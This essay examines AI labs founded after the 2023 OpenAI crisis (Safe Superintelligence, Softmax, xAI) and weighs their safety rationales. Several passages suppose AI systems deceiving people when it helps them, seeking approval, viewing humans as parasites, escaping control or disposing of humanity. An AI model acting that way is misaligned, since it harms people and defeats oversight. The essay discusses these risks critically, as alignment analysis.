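Sutskever confirmed that Toner had told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He signed the letter supporting Altman's return, although he had just called Altman a liar. At the trial he explained that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His signing the letter doesn't show that he ranked safety low, because most of the staff were ready to continue the same work at Microsoft.

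### Sutskever's exit in May 2024

Sutskever had worked on AI safety before he started his new company. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under him and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which could then help align systems smarter than people.

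Both leaders left in May 2024. People often cite the team's end as a reason to think Sutskever left over safety. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, relying on press coverage, recalled that OpenAI had fully dissolved the team, and that Leike said the company had been missing its computing commitments even before then. Another commenter thought that OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing relevant work. The complaint about computing power was Leike's, and attributing it to Sutskever as well would require evidence that he shared it.

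Sutskever gave a different explanation in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Asked under oath why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" and that a new company seemed a better place for it. He said the purpose of Safe Superintelligence was "to do a new and different kind of research". When the lawyer asked what that meant, he said he had a new idea of how to do things and wanted to try it. He did not mention safety in any of these answers.

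Sutskever had good reason to keep his answers short near the end of a seven-hour deposition. A complaint about safety would also have helped Musk's case against OpenAI, in which Sutskever held a stake. So his not mentioning safety is only weak evidence that it wasn't a motive. But his answers fit leaving to pursue a scientific idea at least as well as they fit leaving because he thought OpenAI had become dangerous. Whether that idea was itself about safety depends on what he planned to do at his new company.

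He also said he expected that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will, with few exceptions, be good at handling power, so the choice will resemble one between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get there, but worth trying. A researcher who believes this has some reason to start a lab himself, though others have some reason to ask why he would be an exception.

### Murati's exit in September 2024

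Murati supplied most of the evidence for the memo, yet she signed the letter calling for Altman's return and stayed at OpenAI for another ten months. When she announced her departure on 25 September 2024, she said she wanted time and space for her own exploration. She launched Thinking Machines Lab the following February.

Murati's testimony about the deployment safety board is a more direct complaint about safety procedure than anything Sutskever could offer first-hand. It is also a complaint about being misled, and Bloomberg Government reports that she said Altman had undermined her. In November 2023 she may have thought that Altman was dishonest but that the company was still better off with him than broken up. Her stated reason for leaving doesn't connect Thinking Machines to the safety review, so a safety justification for the new company would have to come from its own plan.

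### Shear and organic alignment

Of the three, only Shear went straight into safety research. After his three days as OpenAI's interim CEO, he worked independently on alignment and agency, according to Softmax. He founded Softmax in San Francisco in 2025 with David Bloomin, an infrastructure engineer, and Adam Goldstein, an entrepreneur who had moved into cell-signalling research at Tufts University. Goldstein now sits on the board as "Founder Emeritus".

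The company's central idea is organic alignment. Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines this as what happens when individuals who depend on each other take on the flourishing of the whole group as a shared goal. Its main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different jobs and have different immediate goals but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy. Families, companies and nations are looser examples.

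Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Obedience fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which the company argues becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. This method would therefore be most reliable on weak AI, where people need it least. In a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, Shear argues for AI that genuinely cares about people and can refuse harmful requests.

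The objection to hierarchy is good, but it doesn't show that the alternative works. In *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear responds to some of the difficulties by saying that organic failures look like cancer, while hierarchical ones look like coups. Each agent has to keep aligning itself and can go wrong at any step, so the group also needs an immune system. On this view, an AI that tries to take over everything has already become cancerous. The article argues that an immune system gives false security if attack is much easier than defence. This seems right, because a body can survive losing many cells, but a single AI far more capable than the others might overpower whatever they sent against it.

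The author also doubts that evolution's record proves much. Evolution produced organic alignment, but it cannot design anything from the top down, so its results do not show that deliberate design would do worse.

A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* raised what may be the most serious problem, that organically aligned AIs could come to see humans as parasites on the group. The commenter had found nothing from Softmax that addressed this. Softmax's definition makes the problem worse because it relies on members needing each other, as muscle cells need the liver, and it is not obvious what a superintelligence would need people for.

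### What Softmax has built

Softmax planned to run simple game-like worlds in which many agents learn together by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). Agents would first learn to align with each other in small groups. Each successful group would then act as a larger, more capable agent and learn to align with others like it, and this would continue until the agents could align with humans. Metta AI, an open-source project along these lines, explores the hypothesis that something like love helps cooperation develop. Its agents choose mates and share rewards in imitation of family bonds.

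The plan's most concrete product was a set of games that Softmax described in *The Alignment League Benchmark*. In the first, Cogs vs Clips, agents on an asteroid gather resources, manage energy and defend their colony against a rogue swarm. They can communicate only through movement and emoji, so they have to work out what their teammates intend. The benchmark repeatedly assigns agents to random teams and measures which ones make their teams do better. If teams with a certain agent average 60 points and teams without it average 50, the agent is probably a good teammate, whatever its individual skill.

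This is a sensible way to measure cooperation, but Cogs vs Clips gives every team a collective score, so an agent never has to choose between the team's interests and its own, the choice that matters most for alignment. A ruthless agent could do very well as long as cooperation benefited it. Softmax planned to add harder games in which agents develop shared goals, and to bring in human players.

Softmax's newer Coworld system has replaced the benchmark, and the original game was tied to infrastructure that no longer exists, according to PyPI's *cogames*, the notice on the games' software package. By November 2026 the company was offering leagues in which people and their coding agents compete in multiplayer games, according to Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat*. Players can compare Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's Codex, improve an agent's memory or train a model of their own. Softmax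 still presents this as research into organic alignment, arguing that today's AI trains mostly on static, single-player problems.

Softmax lists only eight pieces of writing. Five date from March and April 2025, one from April 2026, and two from October 2026, when Shear and Bloomin published a survey of the alignment field and an essay on where trust in AI comes from. None is listed as an experimental paper. Deep Tech Week, an events directory, reports that Softmax raised an undisclosed sum in 2025 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Lionheart Ventures and Plural. A partner from Lionheart sits on the board. The company now describes itself as an independent research lab with a small group of supporters, and lists 21 staff besides Shear and Bloomin.

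### Softmax and the four tests

Softmax passes the reason test more clearly than most companies could. Its 2025 plan would have had no purpose without alignment, and Shear was working on alignment before the company existed. The 2026 leagues do not clearly pass it, since someone could run them as a business with no interest in alignment.

The plan also relies on a mechanism that could turn out to be wrong. According to the staff page, agents that stay aligned with us are the kind that stay aligned with each other. Researchers could test this by checking whether the best teammates in the games also treat people well, even when they could gain by treating them badly. But the plan makes agents more capable at every stage, and the author who questioned Shear worried that the work might mostly advance capabilities. That worry would be justified if cooperation between agents improves long before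 anyone knows whether it extends to humans.

On the public evidence, Softmax's founding does not fully meet the definition of a safety-justified one, because it does not clearly pass the cost test. Shear's interest in safety looks sincere, and he could presumably have earned more elsewhere, but the company's mission statement sets no limit on what it will build, sell or release, and venture investors normally expect a return. Softmax made few promises precise enough to check its conduct against. It still studies the subject it promised to study, but has replaced the benchmark it built for that work.

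Softmax is not a frontier lab either. It trains agents in small simulated worlds, and its customers bring models that other companies made. That may be to its credit, because it can study alignment without competing to build the most capable general model.

### The directors who founded no lab

Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, only Sutskever later founded a frontier lab. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board. Toner would have been an obvious candidate to start a lab if the crisis had driven people who feared for safety to build their own AI, since she had put the mission ahead of the company's survival. The two central figures who started frontier labs, Sutskever and Murati, had both signed the letter asking for Altman back.

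This is only modest evidence about motives, because Sutskever and Murati had the technical reputations to attract billions of dollars, whereas a policy researcher like Toner probably did not, however worried she was. But it counts against the claim that the crisis produced the new labs. Sutskever had doubted Altman for a year before the dismissal and gave a research idea as his reason for leaving, Murati stayed for ten months after the dismissal, and LeCun was not involved. The crisis probably made it easier for Sutskever and Murati to leave, and it may have shaped how they guarded control of their companies, but neither has given it as the reason for starting one.

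## Safe Superintelligence and the plan to release nothing before superintelligence

Sutskever testified that he had left OpenAI to try a new research idea. By then he had spent more than a year at Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In its founding statement of June 2024, SSI calls itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. This means working directly towards superintelligence without selling anything on the way.

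The statement is only a couple of hundred words long and asserts more than it argues. The reasoning behind it seems to be:

1. Commercial pressure makes it harder to do safety work well.
2. A company with a single product, which it does not sell until it is finished, escapes that pressure.
3. Researchers can advance safety and capability together while keeping safety ahead.
4. A small team working out of public view can do all this.

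The statement mentions a "lean" team but not secrecy, which is how SSI has chosen to work since.

Sutskever has filled in some of the gaps, at greatest length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). The transcript is undated, but The Decoder (2025) reported on the interview on 26 November 2025, so it must have been out by then. In it, Sutskever says SSI has raised $3 billion, a figure that went out of date when the chipmaker Nvidia invested the following July. He also voices doubts about the straight shot, so those doubts were public eight months before Nvidia invested.

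### Commercial pressure and gradual release

The claim that commercial pressure gets in the way of safety is the best supported of the four. OpenAI considers its September 2026 pause a competitive setback, and a lab with no customers would at least not lose any by pausing. Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to join a rat race that forces them into difficult trade-offs. He thought it would be nice to focus on research and come out only when ready.

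But a lab that stays out of the market also misses what it could learn there. Patel pointed out that aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and that bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them. He could not think of another engineering field where people had made the end product safer mainly by thinking about safety. The comparison works best for failures that people survive and can study afterwards. It therefore supports releasing a series of weaker systems first, which the straight shot rules out.

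Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would include a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. He moved further towards Patel's position when asked whether SSI still planned to go straight for superintelligence, answering "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time (he guessed 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman), and because he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. He argued that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, and that even most people who work on AI can't imagine what is coming. He said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might become part of SSI's plans.

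This is a large concession, because Sutskever now gives an argument similar to the one Patel had attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic, that releasing weaker systems lets the public get used to them and prepare. If SSI acted on it, its strategy would differ from theirs mainly in that SSI started releasing later.

Sutskever also described superintelligence in a way that makes SSI's original promise to release nothing before it easier to keep. He told Patel to imagine a superintelligent 15-year-old who is eager but knows very little, and who then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel took him to mean a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already can, and Sutskever agreed. SSI could release a learner like that long before it had a system that could already do every job, and still say it had gone straight to superintelligence.

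Such a system would keep changing after its release, so SSI's pre-release safety tests would apply to an earlier version of it. Patel worried that copies of one model could learn different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, making the model superintelligent in practice without anyone improving its software. Sutskever expected competition to push companies into different specialities, so no single model would do everything. When Patel objected that one company could put a copy into every job, Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had a strong intuition that this would not happen. That is a weak answer from a lab that intends to keep safety ahead of capabilities, since the most dangerous stage of the model's development might come after release.

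### Investors in a lab with nothing to sell

SSI says its business model insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. It has no customers, but its investors could still exert such pressure.

According to Singh, SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, dates that round to September 2024 and lists another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks led the 2025 round, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) adds that Google's parent company and Nvidia had also invested. In the same week, Google's cloud business agreed to sell SSI access to Google's AI chips. Google therefore stands to gain from SSI as a shareholder and supplier, while also competing with it to develop AI.

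Earlier in 2025, SSI was reportedly in talks at a valuation of $30 billion. At the time, Palazzolo asked in *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?* why money kept flowing to new model makers with no product or revenue when cheap models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek and others were threatening the margins of established ones. Reuters attributed investors' interest to Sutskever's record of predicting the next big thing in AI. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research for now and that the answer would reveal itself.

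Presumably, the investors have agreed to wait for a return but still expect one. If Sutskever's forecast is right, they might wait until 2045, and few venture funds are set up to wait that long. Globes, the Israeli business newspaper, reported in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a launch, though it did not say who thought so. Having only one product could also make the pressure worse, because SSI would have no other products to earn revenue from if it delayed that one over safety concerns.

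SSI clearly did resist once. Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to buy the company while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He said that he refused, but that his co-founder Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, "in some sense said yes" and left for Meta. Longterm Wiki, a volunteer-style reference site and not a strong source, dates Gross's departure to July 2025. Patel suggested that a co-founder would be unlikely to leave a company that was making lots of breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross had been able to get a lot of money in the near term, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. This is one side's account of a split between founders, but it fits with a company whose remaining staff believed in the plan, or at least expected their shares to be worth more later.

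Sutskever then took over as chief executive. On 27 July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to Vera Rubin, its newest computing platform. The companies did not disclose the size of the investment. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, put it at $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal, and credited Bloomberg with publishing the amount first. Two people told her the deal had come together within weeks. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) also treats the amount as reported, not confirmed. Adding $5 billion to the earlier rounds gives a total of $8 billion, which matches The Economist's figure. Globes puts the total at $7 billion, without a breakdown.

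If the reports are right, about five-eighths of the money SSI has raised came from a single deal with Nvidia, which sells the chips SSI needs. Globes thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Investors call this circular financing, and Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) discusses it in connection with a larger deal Nvidia was considering at the time. The bigger worry for SSI is that its largest known backer benefits when AI companies use more computing power. Nvidia said it entered the partnership to accelerate SSI's growth, though nothing public suggests it has asked SSI to hurry.

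### Generalisation, and whether safety can stay ahead

SSI says it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The promise about safety could be the most demanding any AI lab has made, if it means that research stops whenever safety falls behind. But SSI has never said what it measures, how far ahead safety should be, or who would call a halt, so the promise about safety has no clear meaning, while the promise about speed does.

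Sutskever's comments on generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations, are the best clue to how SSI hopes to do both. He finds it odd that AI models do well on hard tests but badly at some simple things. A model asked to fix a bug in a program may introduce a second bug and, when told about that one, bring back the first. He suspects that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests, and that what the models learn from those tasks doesn't carry over well to anything else.

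Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first student, only more extreme.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people generalise better than machines in seeing and moving, which our ancestors needed for millions of years, but not in mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people are also good at learning those, he concludes that machines probably lack some basic principle of learning. He also allows that human neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the problem harder.

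Sutskever thinks people learn efficiently partly because they have a good value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours because they can tell how badly they are driving without an instructor scoring each turn. In the simple form of reinforcement learning he describes, a model learns nothing until it has produced a complete answer and received a score. He thinks a value function would speed this up, but that a model could eventually get the same results without one, so he considers poor generalisation the deeper problem. He has opinions about how to solve it but would not share them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

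Much of this is research into capability. Later in the interview, Sutskever connected it to safety. He suggested that alignment may be difficult because a model's grasp of human values is fragile, as is its ability to act on them, and asked whether both might be cases of unreliable generalisation. For example, a model trained to be honest in thousands of ordinary conversations might still lie in an unusual one where lying helps it. A model that generalised as people do might understand that it should be honest there too. If so, a single discovery could make AI both more capable and easier to align, and it would make sense to work on the two together.

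The idea that better generalisation would improve safety and capability in tandem has two problems. First, a model that generalises well will reliably extend whatever lesson it has learned, even if the lesson is wrong. If training rewards answers that people approve of, the model might learn to seek approval and then do so very competently in situations nobody had foreseen. People also generalise well, yet many of them lie. Second, even if safety and capability improve together, nothing in the discovery itself keeps safety ahead. Sutskever said that the effect of much better generalisation on alignment was still an unanswerable question.

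Sutskever is at least clear that a breakthrough is needed. He told Patel that what companies are doing now will go some distance and then "peter out". He later clarified, according to The Decoder, that the current approach will keep bringing improvements and not stall, but that something important will still be missing.

### What Sutskever means by safe

SSI's founding statement never defines "safe". In the interview, Sutskever suggested building AI that robustly cares about sentient life, meaning any being that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient itself. He argued that people feel some empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, and that an AI might come to care about others in a similar way.

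Sutskever's account of safety depends on AI being sentient, which he stated without argument. Patel accepted this for the sake of discussion but objected that there could eventually be trillions of AIs. Humans would then be a tiny fraction of all sentient beings, and an AI that cared about sentient life in general might not give humans much weight. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one, but said it had merit and belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to draw on. He also said that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim like this one, and that the answer might be not to build the usual kind of reward-seeking agent.

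People show that a mind can have built-in concern for others, but Sutskever apparently has no method for giving a machine such concern, or none that he would discuss. He finds it mysterious that evolution managed something similar in people. It is easy to see how genes could make us want food that smells good, because smell is a chemical signal, but harder to see how they could make us care about our standing in society, which the brain has to work out from many pieces of information. He had considered whether evolution marks a fixed place in the brain as the thing to care about, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half, and he knew of no good hypothesis.

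He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest superintelligence but was not sure how to impose one. He saw two ways for people to keep a place in a world of powerful AI in the long run. Everyone might have a personal AI that earned money for them and argued for their interests, but then people would only read its reports and no longer take part in anything. Or people might merge with AI through brain implants, so that they understood whatever it understood. He said he did not like this second solution but thought it was the answer.

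Some of Sutskever's predictions have held up well. He told Patel that once AI began to feel powerful, all the companies would become much more paranoid about safety and fierce competitors would start to cooperate. A year later, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence that come close to the cap he had wanted. Under its proposal, developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding set capability levels. To help measure those levels, OpenAI began publishing its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

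Sutskever told Patel that he expected companies' alignment strategies to converge, with everyone wanting their first real superintelligence to care about sentient life or people, or to be democratic. If he is right, there is less need for a separate company to pursue the same strategy. He said SSI differs in its technical approach. That justifies a separate company on safety grounds only if the approach makes AI safer than what the others would have built, and nobody outside the company can judge whether it does.

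### A small team that shows its work to almost nobody

Safe Superintelligence has a small team for a company valued at $32 billion, though its exact size is unclear. Longterm Wiki gives about 20 staff in mid-2025, Wikiwand's *Safe Superintelligence Inc* gives 50 for July 2025, and Globes reported more than 50 in August 2026, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

Sutskever's argument that a small lab can compete is mostly about how the big companies spend their money. He told Patel that they use much of their computing power to serve customers, and much of their staff's time on sales, engineering and product features. Subtracting that, he said, leaves SSI with nearly as much for research as they have, or at least makes the gap much smaller. He added that new ideas rarely need the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 system that made his name, was built with two graphics processors. No experiment in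 the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said OpenAI had to divide that among many projects. He also accepted that much more computing power helps in building the best possible system, but distinguished this from proving an idea. SSI needs to do both, because its one product is supposed to be a superintelligence. The Nvidia deal is consistent with that need. Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up", and the companies said the new hardware would increase its computing power about tenfold. Even so, $8 billion would have paid for less than two years of OpenAI's experiments at the estimated 2025 rate.

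Secrecy could slow the AI race a little. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that when one lab releases a system that works in a new way, rivals learn that something different is possible and start trying to figure it out, even if they cannot see how it works. A lab that releases nothing keeps that information to itself. But SSI gave some of it away through its deal with Nvidia, which announced that it had invested after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Any competitor who read the announcement would conclude that SSI had found something, and Axios described the deal as something of a public validation.

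Because SSI keeps its research secret, nobody independent can check its claims, and no other lab can yet use any safer way to build AI that it may have discovered. The only outsider publicly known to have looked closely at the research is a chipmaker that was deciding whether to invest, and it was presumably interested in whether the research would work. SSI has also published no frontier safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. 机器之心 found in August 2026 that the company had published no research in two years, and that its website had long held little more than the mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

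Secrecy would also make it hard to enforce the limit on power that Sutskever wants. OpenAI already complains that it can't tell what standards other labs follow, and it would have almost no information about SSI's. Some senior people at SSI seem to want a slower pace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that they were among roughly 1,337 AI company employees who signed a 2026 statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. Their signatures do not bind SSI, and the company has not withdrawn the words "as fast as possible".

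### The model that people expected in August 2026

SSI seemed about to release something in August 2026. Early that month Gavin Baker, founder of Atreides, a fund that has invested in SSI, predicted on a podcast that the release would come in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just been given access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name it, but 机器之心 noted that his firm is also an SSI investor. The same day, the commentator Andrew Curran passed on an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends.

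Globes added that a researcher at the University of Toronto, where Sutskever earned his doctorate, had described using a model from an unnamed, low-profile company that seemed to know everything the researcher had written over 15 years. Existing models' parameters normally stay fixed after training, and the models hold a user's document in temporary memory that is cleared when the conversation ends. Globes reported that SSI had apparently found a way for a model to update its parameters while it reads.

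All of this is weak evidence. Casado, Curran and the researcher did not name SSI in the remarks as reported, and the two people who raised expectations most, Baker and Casado, both work for firms that have invested in the company. Sutskever had also discussed continual learning in a widely followed interview nine months earlier, so anyone guessing what SSI was working on would have guessed that. The rumour could still have been true. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant whom Globes interviewed, did not think continual learning would necessarily make a model safer, because constant learning could change the model's nature in unexpected ways.

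SSI had released no model by the end of August, and it seems to have released none by early December 2026. Singh's survey of new labs, published on 22 October, mentions no SSI product. FutureSearch forecast in 2026 that SSI would first have a frontier model around April 2031, the earliest date among the six new labs it assessed, though with very wide error margins. It counts a model as frontier if the model ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that the model is equally good. FutureSearch needed the second condition because SSI deliberately releases nothing.

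### The four tests applied to SSI

SSI probably passes the reason test, but less easily than its name suggests. Without the word "safe", its founding statement would describe a lab that builds superintelligence as fast as it can and sells nothing until it has finished. A scientist with a new theory of learning might well start such a lab. When Patel suggested that Sutskever had presumably founded SSI because he had a safer approach than the other companies, Sutskever answered that he had some promising ideas and wanted to see whether they were correct. But Wikiwand and Globes both report that he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, and he led its Superalignment team before he had a company to promote. Safety and scientific curiosity both seem to be real reasons, and they may be hard to separate in his case.

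SSI has only partly explained how it would make superintelligence safe. Sutskever's idea that better generalisation would make alignment easier is specific enough to be proved wrong, but he offered it as a question and did not say what result would make him abandon it. The founding statement is less specific, saying that scientific breakthroughs will solve the problem but not how.

SSI does best when judged by what it gave up to keep its commitment. Its promise to sell nothing required little sacrifice in June 2024, when it had nothing to sell, but the sacrifice grew later. Sutskever's record includes the GPT models and the research behind OpenAI's o1, so his team could very probably have built a commercial model, and SSI has gone more than two years without one. It also turned down Meta's attempt to buy it. Gross's departure for Meta gives some idea of what a founder could have gained by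 accepting.

Like education in Spence's example, giving up sales separates founders who want to do safety research from those who want to sell products. But it is just as easy for someone who wants to do pure science in peace, or who thinks SSI will be worth far more than $32 billion if left alone. SSI's decision to give up sales is therefore strong evidence that Sutskever did not start the company for quick money, but weaker evidence that he made that decision for the sake of safety.

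The conduct test needs promises that somebody can check. So far SSI has kept its promise to sell nothing before superintelligence, but as far as anyone knows, it has had no finished product to hold back. Nobody can check its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities without knowing what SSI has built, how capable it is, and what its researchers do when they find a problem.

The first release will provide some evidence, although it may be hard to interpret. Sutskever now thinks the public needs to see powerful AI to prepare for it, which gives him a safety reason to release something before superintelligence. His investors would probably like an early release too, for their own reasons. A limited demonstration, with results from outside testers and an explanation of how SSI judged that safety was ahead, would suggest that SSI released it for safety reasons. A paid subscription with no such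 explanation would look much more like the product cycle that SSI said it was founded to avoid.

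## xAI's argument that a truth-seeking AI is a safer one

Musk described his idea for making AI safe on television three months before he announced xAI. He wanted to build an AI that tries to understand the universe, because he thought such an AI would want to preserve humanity. He has defended the idea and added to it ever since.

### From OpenAI to SpaceX

Musk usually starts his account with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. At xAI's launch discussion on 14 July 2023 (Readwise has a rough automatic transcript), he said that Page had not taken AI safety seriously enough and had called him a speciesist for siding with humanity. Google owned DeepMind by then, and Musk estimated that it had about three-quarters of the world's AI talent. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight to Google.

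Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after raising concerns about AI, according to Fortune (2023). Control seems to have mattered too. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyer confronted him at the 2026 trial with his own emails, which showed that he had backed a for-profit structure for OpenAI and a takeover by Tesla.

X.AI Corp. already existed when Musk signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter argued that decisions about the technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In July he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that AGI was going to happen regardless. He said he could either watch or take part, and that he couldn't do much to influence the outcome by watching.

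In April, between the letter and the launch, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would start TruthGPT. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quotes him saying it "might be the best path to safety", since an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to annihilate humans, who are an interesting part of it. In the same interview, Gizmodo reports, he also complained of liberal bias, accusing OpenAI of "training the AI to lie" by making it politically correct.

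xAI (2023) announced itself on 12 July with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". Its team had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research, Tesla and the University of Toronto. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, advised it, according to The Decoder (2023). Two days later Musk said that xAI was definitely competing with OpenAI and Google.

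He also said that xAI was freer than its rivals because it was not publicly traded. xAI bought X, his social network, in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) puts xAI's share of the $1.25 trillion at $250 billion. SpaceX then prepared to sell shares to the public, which would end the advantage Musk had claimed for xAI. He described the merged mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

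### Two arguments under one name

Musk uses "truth-seeking" for two different arguments. The curiosity argument is about what an AI wants:

1. Developers can give an AI the aim of understanding the universe, and it will keep that aim as it grows more capable.
2. Such an AI will find humanity more interesting than anything it could put in humanity's place.
3. It will preserve what it finds interesting.
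4. It will preserve people in a condition that they would want.

The honesty argument is about what an AI says:

1. Some developers train AI to say acceptable things that it has reason to think false.
2. An AI trained this way learns to deceive, or ends up with beliefs that contradict each other.
3. A powerful AI that deceives people, or reasons from contradictions, is dangerous.
4. An AI trained to say what it thinks is true avoids these faults.

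Musk connects understanding the universe to honesty by pointing out that a deluded mind only thinks it understands. He is right, but this shows that understanding requires accurate beliefs, not that it requires honest speech. A con artist, for example, needs an accurate picture of the victim to deceive them, and a curious AI might deceive anyone who tried to interrupt its research. Honesty doesn't guarantee safety either, because an honest AI might tell us truthfully that it was about to get rid of us.

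### Whether a curious AI would keep us

*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten three days after the launch discussion, makes the basic objection that an AI could find people interesting and still harm them. Plenty of scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but this rarely benefits the flies. An AI might learn more about people by keeping them in tanks, or by making half of them suffer as a control group.

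Curiosity also runs out. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before drowning. An AI that had satisfied its curiosity about flourishing humans could likewise lose interest in them.

A truth-seeking AI might also find more interesting uses for the same matter. Alexander imagines an AI that scans everyone, runs simulations of them that need little compute, and takes the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raised a milder version of this objection with Musk, asking why humans would be more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into.

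Musk's reply is his fullest defence of the argument. He said that humanity is more interesting than rocks, that eliminating it would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This is somewhat persuasive, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could use the whole solar system would give up very little energy by leaving the planet alone.

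But even if preserving humanity would require little of the AI, that is enough only if the AI prefers people as they are to everything else it could do with the Earth. Musk compared humans only with rocks and identical robots, but the AI could choose anything physically possible. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that it could simply make the robots different from each other. He adds that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Alexander gives a similar example of an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and which becomes certain by emptying the solar system.

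When Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees through it, Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. But chimpanzees are endangered, partly because people wanted their forests for other things.

All of this assumes that xAI could make an AI curious, which Alexander doubts. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour until the AI has more power. An AI that explores ruins and sends probes to Neptune might really be drawn to complexity by some mathematical measure, and could end up preferring random noise to people. Every lab has this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes mistakes harder to undo. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and then order it to stop, whereas an AI built to put curiosity first might carry on.

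Musk's reply to this is that obedience won't last. He told Patel it would be foolish to assume that people could control silicon intelligence a million times greater than their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in court in April 2026 he compared AI to a very smart child whom you can't control once it grows up but can raise to be honest and good. If he is right, an AI's values matter more than its obedience. But being good is a moral value, and in 2023 he had offered curiosity as an alternative to programming morality, because programming morality raises the question of whose morality to use. His smart child sounds closer to the AI Sutskever and Shear want, which cares about people directly, than to one that finds them interesting.

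The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is correct, intelligence alone will not produce the missing concern. That is a reason to doubt that an AI good at finding the truth will have good values as a result, though it does not refute the curiosity argument, since Musk means to choose the goal. When Patel raised the example of physicists who made discoveries under the Nazis and the Soviets, Musk said that scientists stuck in such a system will do their physics within it, which more or less concedes that being good at finding the truth does not ensure good values.

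### What went wrong with HAL 9000

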